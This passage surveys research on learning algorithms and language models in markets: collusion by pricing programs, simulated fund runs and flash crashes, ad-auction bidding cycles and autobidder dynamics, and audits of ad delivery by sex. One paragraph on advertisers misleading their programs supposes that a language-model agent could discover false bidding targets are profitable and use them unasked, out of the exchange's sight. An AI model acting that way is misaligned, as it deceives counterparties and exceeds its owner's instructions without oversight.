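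Economists described the basic strategy decades before AI traders existed. Speculators buy, the price rises, trend followers buy because it has risen, and the speculators sell to them at the peak. The speculators exploit the trend followers' rule, as a sandwich bot exploits a waiting order. This can push the price past the true value, whereas the collusion described above leaves it short because traders hold back.

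### Doubts about learned collusion

The best-known critique is *Artificial Collusion* (2022), by Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel. They examined the inner workings of the Q-learning program used in the pricing experiments and concluded that the program gave no immediate reason for alarm. They then set out the evidence needed to establish that a pricing program threatens competition.

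One problem is the length of training. With fifteen possible prices and a memory of one round, a program facing one rival has 225 states and must estimate 3,375 values, while the best price in each state keeps changing as the rival learns. The Q-learners in *Ex Machina* trained for 500,000 rounds and chose prices at random in about 100,000 of them. That would take nearly 1,400 years at one price a day but about six days at one decision a second, so training time is a smaller obstacle in trading than in retail. Even so, few firms would pay for 100,000 random trades. They would train the program on a simulator first, and the simulated rivals might behave quite differently from real ones.

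Dou and colleagues also gave every speculator the same algorithm with the same settings. They say this helps both kinds of collusion but isn't strictly necessary, and they argue that real firms would converge on similar, basic algorithms. In their view, if one firm adopted a better algorithm, the others would have to follow and everyone's profits would shrink, so no firm would start. That argument is weak, because the same reasoning applies to London's fastest trading firms, which keep buying faster equipment anyway. Dou and colleagues more plausibly suggest that firms will end up with similar programs because they build on the same underlying models.

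The programs' settings affect the two kinds of collusion differently. Under biased learning, profits rise with the forgetting rate, and the amount of exploration makes little difference. Under price triggers, programs that explore more need a lower learning rate to reach high profits. In July 2025, Dou listed the paper as under revision for the *American Economic Review*, so it had not yet completed peer review.

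### Two kinds of program face the same choice

In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Q-learners and language models played the same game, so the effect of the program can be separated from that of the market. In the game, investors in a mutual fund can redeem their shares for cash. The fund sells assets at a discount to pay them, and the investors who stay bear the cost.

There are 50 investors, of whom 30 make a choice and 20 always stay. An investor who redeems gets 1. If W investors redeem, each one who stays gets

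(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ,

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the quality of the fund's investments. With θ at 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 others do. The right choice therefore depends on what everyone else does, and both "all stay" and "all redeem" are equilibria. Below 0.5, redeeming is always better. Above about 0.77, staying is better even if all the others leave.

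Both kinds of program chose correctly at the extremes of θ. In between, the Q-learners all switched from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.56, where the two choices pay the same if every other investor is equally likely to redeem or stay. The language-model investors were all copies of DeepSeek's R1 with identical instructions, but they made different choices in this middle range. Some expected the others to stay, some expected them to redeem, and some assumed that either was equally likely.

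Anand and colleagues then made the fund risky. It now paid a return of 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. The language models behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learners redeemed far more, even where staying was better whatever the others did. They switched to staying only when θ reached about 0.85.

The cause is the same asymmetry between good and bad luck as in the trading experiment. This game has no future rewards, so the updated estimate is 0.9 times the old estimate plus 0.1 times the payoff. Suppose θ is 0.8, nobody redeems, and a program correctly estimates the value of staying at 1.6. Each default multiplies the estimate by 0.9, so five in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the guaranteed payoff of 1 from redeeming. Five consecutive defaults happen about once in 3,000 attempts, so they are unlikely in a short trial and likely in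 a long one. After that, the program stays only when it explores, which it does less and less often. Its withdrawals also lower the payoff of those who stay, which reduces their estimates too.

In the simulations at this value of θ, the programs first learned to stay and later reversed, so stopping early would have made the fund appear stable. Programs with high learning rates reversed sooner, and the slowest learners had not reversed when the run ended.

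A further test changed how much investors lost in a default but kept the average return constant. When investors recovered 0.75 instead of nothing, the point at which Q-learners began to stay fell by about 0.2. Since the average return was the same, the extra redemptions when investors recovered nothing must have come from the variability of the payoffs. This is stronger evidence about the cause than a comparison of two real funds could provide.

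Caution after bad luck thus made the speculators richer in one experiment and the fund's investors poorer in the other. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) describes the contrast as "win-win" against "lose-lose". Nobody can therefore predict a learning program's effect from its code alone, because the same flaw helps or hurts its owner depending on the market.

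The evidence on language models is thinner. When each investor received a slightly different private estimate of θ, the language models all used the same rule, redeeming if their estimate was below a threshold, and their redemptions closely matched economic theory. But they may have recognised the problem from their training data, since the prompt spelled out the equations and their written reasoning called the problem a "global game", its textbook name. Anand and colleagues tested two other prompts, including one in plain narrative, but only in the version without private estimates. Removing the financial setting reduced redemptions somewhat, so wording affected behaviour even when the payoffs were identical.

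### Shared information and shared errors

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examined how prices change as language models replace random traders. The simulated market had a single share, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The traders saw the current price and a noisy signal of the value. For each of the three models tested, the more traders used it, the closer the price stayed to the value. When every trader used a language model, the average gap between price and value ranged from 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

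The result reversed when the researchers fed every trader the same misleading commentary. In each round, the traders received eight items with the same message, that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and they should use a lower one. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% to 68% of orders pushed the price towards the value, compared with all of them under neutral commentary.

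A formula explains why adding more traders doesn't help. Let σ² be the variance of one trader's error, c the correlation between any two traders' errors, and N the number of traders. The variance of their average error is

(1 − c) × σ² / N + c × σ².

As N grows, the first part shrinks toward zero, leaving only the second. In a separate experiment, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations and estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second part at 0.010. With a thousand independent traders, the variance would be about 0.00002, but at this level of correlation it stays at about 0.010, nearly half of a single trader's variance.

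The claim about better models also comes from that experiment, in which pairs of models with higher scores on general tests made more similar errors, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. If this holds up, buying models from several companies offers less protection than it appears to. But the sample was only seven models. These make 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so a standard regression that treats the pairs as independent will understate the uncertainty.

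The paper's title also overstates the results of its market simulations. The simulations compared three models and didn't establish that pricing errors grew with model capability. The errors came from shared information that contradicted a correct signal, together with an instruction to act on it. The market also had no traders who ignored the commentary and bought whenever the price was too low. Despite these limits, the simulations show that language-model traders improve prices when their shared information is sound, and can make prices worse than random trading would when it is false.

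### From one headline to a crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, did include traders who buy below the true value. The study first measured how three language models trade, then built a market in which hundreds of simple agents copied the measured decisions. In the measurements, each model managed 300 shares and was given recent prices, sometimes with an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they received the report, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

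The models behaved differently when there was no headline. Luna never traded on price alone. After a steep fall, DeepSeek often sold if its position was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought.

In the simulated market, a false headline alone moved the price by 0.1%. Wang and Saxena defined a flash crash as a price fall of at least 5%. With 100 agents following DeepSeek's decisions, the headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. This rose to 30% with 150 agents and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever model the agents followed. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, so hundreds of orders to sell whole positions arrived within four minutes of the news, faster than the other traders could buy.

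Some agents could also deepen a fall that began elsewhere. A large sale modelled on the 2010 flash crash lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents, and by 17.3% when 400 DeepSeek agents sold as well. Luna agents didn't deepen the fall, because they didn't react to prices. A model can therefore start a crash without amplifying one that begins elsewhere, so a test for only one of these dangers would miss the other.

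Wang and Saxena cite Robinhood, an American retail broker, as reporting more than 150,000 real agentic trading accounts by September 2026. That figure isn't comparable to the 200 agents in the simulation, which all held the same thinly traded share, in positions worth $30,000 each, and nearly all received the same false report. A real account may hold something else, check a second source or not trade that day. The useful figure would be the number of agents that hold the same small company's shares and read the same news feed, but only brokers could supply it.

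### Simulated shops

Language models can also raise prices without the long training that Q-learning needs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices in repeated competition. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, so the objection about training time does not apply to them. Apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially changed how far above that level the prices were. This sensitivity makes the results harder to generalise, because a shop's actual instructions may resemble none of those in the experiment.

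In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025), customers have agents too, which search for and buy services from agents that sell for businesses. The buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. Sellers in such a market would have good reason to compete on speed, even though no exchange rule rewards the fastest.

The pricing experiment represents customers with a formula, so researchers can calculate their losses but can't observe them adapting. In Microsoft's market, a buyer can lose because its own agent chose badly, even if sellers don't cooperate. An investigator looking into high prices on a platform run by agents would need to distinguish cooperation among sellers from bad choices by buyers' agents.

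### How to validate a simulation

Ordinary testing standards are a minimum, and many studies of trading agents don't meet them. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, reviewed 80 systems that their developers had tested in a simulated or live market. Only 50 of the studies reported a split by time that kept later data out of training, and 47 reported transaction costs. Forty-eight dealt with *survivorship*, the error of testing only on companies that still exist. Even a study that does all of this may only have tested one agent against recorded prices. A simulation of interacting programs needs further checks:

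1. Begin with a case that has a known answer. Anand and colleagues ran their game with a single investor, and both kinds of program switched near the correct θ of 0.5. In Wang and Saxena's market, other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price falls below value. A sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, should therefore hold the price about $2.50 below $100. The simulation gave 2.6%.
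2. Reproduce facts that nobody used to choose the settings. Wang and Saxena sized their largest sale to resemble the crash of 2010, so the resemblance is no evidence that the market is realistic. Whether the same settings also produce a believable volume of trading on a calm day would be a better test.
3. Vary the learners. Change the learning rate, the exploration and the length of training, and plot the result over time instead of reporting the last round.
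4. Mix the populations. Replace one of the identical programs with a fixed rule, a different model or a better learner, and see whether the newcomer profits and whether the pattern survives it. Biased learning in particular may not.
5. Change the names and the wording. When Wang and Saxena showed Gemini a false 2013 news post about an attack on the White House, it sold in 28% of cases and often identified the hoax. When they replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96%. A test on famous events may measure memory instead of judgement.
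6. Measure the effect of small samples. Wang and Saxena had nine answers from each model for each market state. When they resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned an ordinary large sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%, so the single figure they had obtained, 92%, means little. The deepening of the 2010-sized crash by 400 DeepSeek agents was much more stable, at 15.8% to 18.1%.

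Researchers need to check that simulated agents behave like people before using them as substitutes. In classroom trading experiments, human subjects have often produced bubbles and crashes. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put language models in the same kind of market and found that prices mostly stayed near the asset's true value and that the agents' results varied less than people's. A simulation that uses language models in place of investors could therefore miss a bubble that real investors would create.

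Finally, a study should state which of its findings don't apply outside its simulation. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) says that its results describe simulated agents and are not forecasts of real crises, but this general disclaimer doesn't tell readers which findings to discard. For the false-headline experiment, a useful statement would separate the mechanism from the numbers. Agents that sell their whole positions within minutes of each other because of one unchecked report can overwhelm the buyers in a thinly traded share. The threshold of about 200 agents is specific to the simulated market's depth, the agents' positions and the three models used, and it would have to be estimated again if any of these changed.

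## Modelling advertising auctions in which programs bid against programs

Advertising auctions suit mathematical modelling because they run on explicit rules and programs place most of the bids.

### How publishers sell a slot

When someone opens a news page, the publisher's software typically sends an *ad exchange* a short description of the reader and the advertising slot. The exchange auctions the slot by passing the description to programs that bid on behalf of advertisers. The programs have roughly a tenth of a second to reply, and the winner's advertisement appears as the page finishes loading. Search engines run a similar auction for each query, except that advertisers leave standing bids for a keyword and pay only when somebody clicks.

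The winner pays its own bid in a *first-price* auction and the highest losing bid in a *second-price* auction. Suppose a slot is worth 4 cents to one advertiser and 3 cents to another. The first advertiser can safely bid 4 cents in a second-price auction, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. In a first-price auction, bidding 4 cents would leave it no profit. It would rather bid just over 3 cents, so it has a reason to keep track of its rival.

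A search page has several ad slots. In a *generalised second-price auction*, each advertiser pays the bid of the next-highest bidder. Bidding one's true value is no longer always best, because a lower slot at a much lower price may be a better deal.

### The bidding cycles of early search advertising

The company later called Overture began auctioning search advertisements in 1997 under a first-price rule. In *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006) explain why this rule was unstable. In their example, the top slot on a page gets 200 clicks an hour and the second gets 100. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2.

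The $4 advertiser bids $2.01, which guarantees it a slot because the $2 advertiser won't go above $2. The $10 advertiser then needs to bid only $2.02 to take the top slot. The $4 advertiser raises its bid to $2.03, and the two keep outbidding each other by a cent.

The climb stops when the $4 advertiser would earn as much in the second slot at $2.01 as in the top slot at the current price b:

200 × (4 − b) = 100 × (4 − 2.01), so b is about $3.005.

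If bids are in whole cents, the $10 advertiser eventually bids $3.00. The $4 advertiser could outbid it at $3.01 and earn $198 an hour, but it would earn $199 from the second slot at $2.01. It therefore lowers its bid to $2.01, the $10 advertiser lowers its own to $2.02, and the two start outbidding each other again.

The table shows hourly averages over a full cycle, assuming every step takes equally long. It compares them with a generalised second-price auction in which everyone bids honestly, and with the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) rule, which charges each advertiser for the loss its presence causes the others. Without the $10 advertiser, the $4 advertiser would gain 100 clicks worth $400 and the $2 advertiser would gain 100 worth $200. The $10 advertiser therefore pays $600 under VCG, or $3 a click.

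| Dollars an hour | First-price cycle | Second price, honest bids | VCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of the $10 advertiser | 1,131 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Profit of the $4 advertiser | 223 | 200 | 200 |
| Search engine's revenue | 752 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Total | 2,106 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

The cycle wastes about $294 an hour because half the time the top slot goes to the advertiser that values it less. The search engine and the $10 advertiser bear the cost, while the $4 advertiser gains slightly. The search engine's loss depends heavily on the comparison, because it would earn 6% more under VCG and 33% more with honest second-price bids.

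The search engine's revenue also depends on how quickly advertisers can change their bids. Edelman and colleagues suppose that the $10 advertiser has a fast bidding program while the others can change their bids only once a day. The $4 advertiser then gains nothing by bidding above $2.01, since the program will outbid it almost at once. The top slot sells for $2.02 all day, and the search engine's revenue falls to $605 an hour. It would stay at $605 even if a click were worth $50 to each of the top two advertisers.

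### What Overture's records show

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, obtained every bid on 1,000 of Overture's top keywords from June 2002 to June 2003. Some advertisers used a program supplied by Overture, which asked for the most they would pay for a click and then raised their bid a cent at a time to reach the highest slot available within that limit. The program also lowered the bid whenever it could do so without losing a place. When two advertisers used such programs on the same keyword, their bids repeatedly climbed gradually and then collapsed. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this sawtooth pattern for most keywords and in most periods.

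To calculate the lost revenue, they estimated what a click was worth to each advertiser from the advertiser's highest bid each week, reasoning that nobody bids more than a click is worth to them. They also assumed that an advertisement in second place gets 77.7% as many clicks as one in first place, and one in tenth place gets 7.8% as many. Then they calculated what VCG would have charged if all advertisers had bid what a click was worth to them. For keywords with at least ten bidders on average, VCG would have raised 7% more revenue if each keyword counts equally, or 9% more if the keywords have equal numbers of searches.

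Across all the keywords, though, VCG would have raised about a third less than Overture earned, because an advertiser with few rivals displaces little and so pays little under VCG. Edelman and Ostrovsky argue that the busier keywords are the relevant group because the number of bidders was growing. That forecast is reasonable, but it means the headline figure describes where the market was heading more than what Overture lost in 2002.

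An earlier draft, Edelman and Ostrovsky's *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2005), used the same bids and estimates of value but compared them mainly with honest bidding in a second-price auction. By that measure, Overture would have earned at least 14% more over all the keywords, and the draft suggested that a search engine might be losing over $400 million a year. The published paper relies on VCG instead, because honest bidding is not generally the best strategy in a generalised second-price auction. Over all the keywords, switching to VCG turned the estimated loss from cycling into a gain.

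Both versions describe their estimates as lower bounds, since an advertiser's value may exceed its highest bid. But if an advertiser's value falls during the week, its highest bid will overstate its value on the later days, which biases the estimate upward.

Advertisers lose too, according to Edelman and Ostrovsky, because they pay for bidding software and consultants. If advertisers with more relevant sites generally bid more, searchers also sometimes see a less useful advertisement at the top.

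### Did second-price rules end the cycles?

Google adopted generalised second-price auctions in 2002, and Overture, by then part of Yahoo!, followed. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* presents a model in which bids can cycle under both first-price and second-price rules, and reports signs of such cycles in detailed bidding records from two leading search engines.

Edelman and Ostrovsky had no bid data from after the change, so they checked the top advertisement for ten search terms about every seven minutes for twelve days in 2005. On both search engines, the top advertiser changed after a median of 14 minutes. They took this as a sign that strategic bidding was still widespread.

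The median makes the rankings look less stable than they were. For "arthritis" on Google, the paper lists fifteen consecutive spells at the top, with a median length of 14 minutes. A site called StudyForKneePain had eight of those spells and Kaiser Permanente, a health care company, had the other seven. But Kaiser's spells lasted only about seven minutes each, so StudyForKneePain held the top place 98% of the time. The pattern would fit a fast program defending its place against a slower rival, as the paper suggests. However, Google ranked advertisements partly by how often people clicked on them, so the order could change without anyone changing a bid. Hal Varian's study of Google's prices, which Edelman and colleagues cite, found that a stable equilibrium described those prices reasonably well.

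### Programs that bid to a target

Overture's program needed a maximum bid for each keyword. An *autobidder* needs only a budget or a target return, and sets the bids itself. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, give the example of an advertiser that wants as many purchases as possible at no more than $2 each. If a click has a 5% chance of leading to a purchase, it is worth 10 cents under that target. Let v be a slot's value in this sense, x equal 1 if the program wins the slot and 0 if it doesn't, and p the payment. The program's task is to

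maximise Σ v·x, subject to Σ p ≤ Σ v·x.

The program therefore maximises the value it wins, while an ordinary bidder maximises value minus payment. Suppose two slots are together worth $8 and cost $7, and a third is worth $7 and costs $8. An ordinary bidder buys only the first two. An autobidder buys all three, using the $1 surplus on the first two to cover the $1 loss on the third, and pays $15 for slots worth $15.

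A common method is to multiply every value by the same number m, the *multiplier*, and bid the result. After each round the program compares what it won with what it paid:

new m = old m + η × (value won − payment),

where η sets the size of the step. If the program has done better than its target, it bids more for everything in the next round. If it has overspent, it bids less.

Two advertisers bid for two slots, A and B, sold under the second-price rule. In an example from Paes Leme and colleagues, advertiser 1 values A at 2 and B at 1, and advertiser 2 values A at 1 and B at 2. Here is one round with η at 0.1 and slightly unequal starting multipliers.

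| | Advertiser 1 | Advertiser 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| Bid for A | 3.00 | 1.40 |
| Bid for B | 1.50 | 2.80 |
| Result | Wins A, pays 1.40 | Wins B, pays 1.50 |
| Value minus payment | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| New multiplier | 1.56 | 1.45 |

The gap between the multipliers has grown from 0.10 to 0.11. Each program's multiplier sets the price the other pays, so the program with the higher multiplier raises the price of its rival's slot and slows the growth of its rival's multiplier. The gap keeps growing by 10% a round, and after 28 rounds advertiser 1 can outbid advertiser 2 for slot B as well. When the programs adjust continuously, the multipliers end at 2 and 1, and advertiser 1 wins both slots, paying 3 in total for slots it values at 3.

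Had the programs started exactly level, each would have kept its preferred slot at a price of 2. The publisher's revenue and the advertisers' total value would each have been 4 instead of 3. Advertiser 2 loses most, but its program's report would show no problem, because the program won nothing and spent nothing and so never broke its target. An investigator who checked each program against its own target would find that both met it.

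### Bids that never settle

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two autobidders always settle under second-price rules, provided that each slot is a tiny part of the total and the multipliers don't grow without limit. Three autobidders may never settle. This can happen when each advertiser has a favourite slot and a weaker interest in the next advertiser's favourite. If the first raises its multiplier, the second pays more for its slot and has to cut its own multiplier. That makes the third's slot cheaper, so the third bids more, which raises the price the first pays and forces it to cut back. The bids then continue to cycle.

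In simulations of longer rings, the multipliers keep cycling if the number of advertisers is odd. If it is even, they settle so that high and low multipliers alternate around the ring. The table shows which results the paper proves and which it only simulates.

| Behaviour | Status | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs settle | Proved | Second price, many tiny slots, multipliers that stay bounded |
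| Rings of three or five cycle, and a ring of four settles | Simulated | Values drawn from chosen distributions |
| Regular cycles, or several rhythms that never line up | Proved possible | Advertisers and values designed for the purpose |
| Multipliers that carry out the steps of a logic circuit | Proved possible | The same |
| Any number of programs settles at a multiplier of 1 | Proved | First price, many tiny slots |

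The result about logic circuits limits what anyone can predict about such a market. If its bids always settled quickly, running the auction would be a fast way to solve computational problems for which no fast method is known.

The first-price result supports first-price auctions only if programs still multiply every value by the same number. That strategy is good under second-price rules but may be poor under first-price rules, so advertisers might switch to programs that the proof doesn't cover. Overture's programs instead bid for a position on the page, and their bids cycled under a first-price rule.

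All these results assume that values, targets and the slots on offer stay fixed and that each program predicts them perfectly. Most of the proofs show that some set of advertisers would produce the behaviour, but not how common such sets are. The paper was written entirely by Google employees but contains no data from live auctions, so it doesn't show whether real autobidders cycle.

Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, take the theory further. In a *chaotic* system, tiny differences in the starting point grow until long-range prediction becomes impossible. Their simplest case uses the same two advertisers and slots, with equal starting multipliers and an update rule that multiplies instead of adding:

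new m = old m × exp(η × (2 − old m)).

When η is below 1, a multiplier that starts near 2 settles there. When η is about 1.1, the multiplier can alternate between 1 and 3 forever, so each advertiser pays 1 for a slot worth 2 in one round and 3 in the next. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the bids are chaotic when η is about 1.61 or higher.

A cautious engineer would avoid this case even without knowing about it. The steps are very large. At a step size of 1.1, a program that bought a slot for half its value would triple all its bids in the next round. The proof also requires the two programs to start exactly level, and the chaos disappears if their multipliers cannot fall below 1.

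The paper's other main result doesn't depend on large steps. Anagnostides and colleagues design a market whose multipliers, adjusting continuously, closely reproduce the behaviour of *Chua's circuit*, an electronic circuit known to behave chaotically. They prove that at every moment the market moves in nearly the same direction as the circuit. Because small errors can grow, this doesn't prove that the market is chaotic. For that they rely on numerical tests, which show nearby paths separating exponentially but lack the rigorous error bounds used in an earlier proof for the circuit. The evidence is strong, but the abstract's claim of formally chaotic behaviour is better supported for programs that adjust in steps than for programs that adjust continuously.

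Chaotic bids don't necessarily cost anybody money. In the two-advertiser case, the publisher's average revenue stayed at 4, the same as with steady bids. The result was worse in another example, where a single autobidder faced *reserve prices*, the minimum prices a publisher will accept. The publisher's revenue and the advertiser's value both averaged 2 with steady bids, but only about 1.33 with the largest step the example allows. Earlier work that Anagnostides and colleagues cite shows that, for a related family of programs, the total value advertisers receive is at least half the best possible even if bids never settle, when each advertiser's value is capped at what it can pay.

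Bids are erratic in the reserve-price example even though it has no rival bidder, so erratic bids are weak evidence of an interaction. An investigator should first replay the program against fixed prices, as in the test that distinguishes Knight Capital's malfunction from a flash crash.

### Programs that learn to bid low

An autobidder of this kind follows a fixed rule. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) instead had Q-learning programs, like those in the trading simulations, bid against each other repeatedly. The programs tacitly colluded under first-price rules, settling on bids below the slot's value, but did not do so under second-price rules.

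Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to the reward for outbidding a rival by the smallest possible step. Suppose a slot is worth $1 and the rival has just bid 20 cents. Under a first-price rule, a bid of 25 cents earns 75 cents and a bid of 95 cents earns only 5 cents. The programs therefore return to low bids together after a period of random experimentation. Under a second-price rule, both bids earn 80 cents, so a program has no reason to keep its bid close to its rival's.

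When Google switched to first-price auctions, it began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested this feature and found that it made the bidding more competitive. In the trading simulations, more informative prices had helped some of the programs collude, so giving programs more information can either increase or reduce competition.

The finding depends on the programs' initial estimates of what each bid would earn, which Banchio and Skrzypacz set very high. With a discount factor of 0.9, each estimate would start at $10, the value of winning a $1 slot for free in every round forever. No bid can earn that much, so the programs try every bid before they settle. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) repeated the experiment with other settings and concluded that the collusive outcome depends on the ones Banchio and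 Skrzypacz chose. In its version, two bidders who each value the slot at $1 should bid 90 or 95 cents in the first-price equilibrium.

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) compared the revenue from first-price and second-price rules with several kinds of program. With Q-learning and constant values, the choice of rule made almost no difference. Second-price auctions earned more with *contextual bandits*, programs that learn which action brings the highest reward in each situation but don't plan ahead. First-price auctions earned more in experiments that appear to have used *pacing* programs, which spread a budget over time. A publisher therefore can't choose the better rule without knowing which programs its advertisers use.

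When programs learn to bid low, the publisher loses revenue and the winning advertiser saves the same amount. If two programs settle at 30 cents for a slot that would otherwise sell for 90, that amount is 60 cents. Readers may also be worse off if the publisher responds by adding more advertisements or putting articles behind a paywall. Shoppers benefit only if advertisers pass on the saving.

### Advertisers who mislead their own programs

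An advertiser can also manipulate an auction through what it tells its own program. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2022), Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan studied learning programs that do about as well over time as the best fixed bid would have done. Each advertiser tells its program how much it values the item, and the program bids. Advertisers can gain by reporting a false value under second-price rules, but an honest report is always best under first-price rules. The reverse is true when people bid directly in a single auction.

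The reason is that a program learns little when it always loses. Suppose a click is worth $1.00 to one advertiser and 90 cents to another, and both report these values honestly to their programs. The first advertiser's program wins. The second's loses whether it bids 50 cents or 90, so it has no reason to settle on 90, and its bids might average 60 cents. If the second advertiser instead claims that a click is worth $1.10, its program wins. If the other program's losing bids then average 67 cents, the second advertiser gains 23 cents a click. The cost falls on the advertiser that valued the click more, and on the publisher, which no longer receives the full second price.

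A false report can also change the outcome in the autobidding example with slots A and B. If both multipliers start at 1.40 and both advertisers report truthfully, each keeps its favourite slot. But if advertiser 2 tells its program for one round that the slots are worth 10% more than they are, its multiplier rises to 1.48 and its rival's to about 1.45. Advertiser 2 can then report truthfully, and its lead will still grow until it wins both slots. It still meets its real target, while its rival wins nothing and the publisher earns 3 instead of 4.

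Language models may eventually supply these reports. Few can answer within the tenth of a second that an exchange allows, so they are better suited to choosing an autobidder's targets than to placing each bid. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in their pricing study that language models reached high prices without long training, and they report that their results extend to auctions. An agent that sets targets and sees the weekly results could discover by experiment that a false target is profitable, even if its owner never asked it to mislead anyone. The exchange would see only the bids, so an investigator would need the agent's record of the targets it set and when it changed them.

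## Auditing who sees an advertisement when bidding is automated

The bids in an advertising auction help decide which jobs, homes and loans people hear about, although those people take no part in the auction. Researchers can study the results without seeing the bids by buying advertisements themselves and recording who receives them.

### A science careers advertisement that reached more men

Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran the same advertisement on Facebook in 191 countries, open to all men and women over 18. The website offered up to 20 cents a click, and later raised the offer to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries where too few people had seen the advertisement. Facebook reported clicks and *impressions*, the number of times the advertisement appeared on a screen.

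| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Clicks, men | Clicks, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 1,156 | 1,171 |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 873 | 758 |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 501 | 480 |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 413 | 414 |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 320 | 363 |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 307 | 321 |
| Total | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 3,570 | 3,507 |

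Men received about 28% more impressions than women overall, and 45% more among people aged 35 to 44. Lambrecht and Tucker checked several explanations. Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did, which is evidence against the explanation that Facebook had learned that women ignore such advertisements. Women also made up 54% of Facebook's American users and were more active than men, so the gap is unlikely to be due to women using Facebook less.

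Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the gap arose because Facebook had picked up local prejudice about women's work. The gap was not significantly larger in countries that scored low on World Bank measures of women's education, employment and equality. But they counted countries with no data as low scorers, and the equality index covered only 42 countries, which weakens the check.

They also considered whether Facebook was aiming for equal numbers of clicks from each group, but rejected the idea because clicks varied widely between age groups. However, men and women clicked nearly equally at most ages, so their check doesn't fully rule out the idea.

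### How rival bidders crowd out a group

Lambrecht and Tucker's preferred explanation is *crowding out*, in which other advertisers' demand for a group reduces how often that group sees an advertisement. In an example with invented prices, an employer bids 1 cent per showing of a job advertisement in second-price auctions while 1,000 men and 1,000 women are online. The highest rival bid is 0.8 cents for each man and for 500 of the women. A clothes shop bids 1.5 cents for each of the other 500 women.

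The employer wanted to reach everyone and the clothes shop only wanted customers, but the employer wins the auctions for all the men and only half of the women, so two-thirds of its audience is male. It pays $12 for 1,500 impressions. A program set to buy as many impressions as possible for $12 would buy the same ones, since reaching the remaining women would cost another $7.50.

In this example the employer pays 0.8 cents for each man and for each woman it reaches. Lambrecht and Tucker also found nearly equal prices, with the average click costing 12.086 cents for men and 12.087 cents for women. A thousandth of a cent can't explain a 28% gap, although Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports Tucker's comment that such differences can add up. The average covers only the auctions that the advertisement won, so it omits the losing bids, which are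 the important ones here, as failed orders are in a speed race.

To estimate the missing prices, Lambrecht and Tucker collected the bids that Facebook recommended for each group. These averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. The premium was about 13 cents at ages 25 to 34 and 10 cents at 35 to 44, where the delivery gap was also large. But it was only about 3 cents at 45 to 54, where men still received 37% more impressions. They call their evidence on rival bids suggestive rather than conclusive.

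Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested crowding out more directly by running identical Facebook advertisements with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. Crowding out would produce this shift, because a larger budget can win more of the expensive auctions.

Price isn't the only cause, though. *STEM and teens* (Cecere, Jean and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that advertised science studies to French teenagers. Girls received 24 fewer impressions than boys on average, even though both cost the same to reach.

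### How to run a delivery audit

An auditor who wants to isolate the platform's part in this needs to hold everything else constant:

1. Write two advertisements that differ in one respect, such as the picture or the employer. Link them to real pages, so that people who click aren't misled.
2. Give both the same budget, objective, bidding settings and audience, and run them at the same time. They then face the same rival bidders and the same people online.
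3. Build an audience of known composition. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race and LinkedIn doesn't report their sex, but both report location. An auditor can use public voter records to pick only men from one half of a state's counties and only women from the other half, so that a viewer's county reveals the viewer's sex.
4. Repeat the test with the halves swapped, in case the counties themselves differ. Use fresh audiences, because the platform may have learned from the first run who responds.
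5. Test whether the difference between the two audiences is larger than chance would explain.

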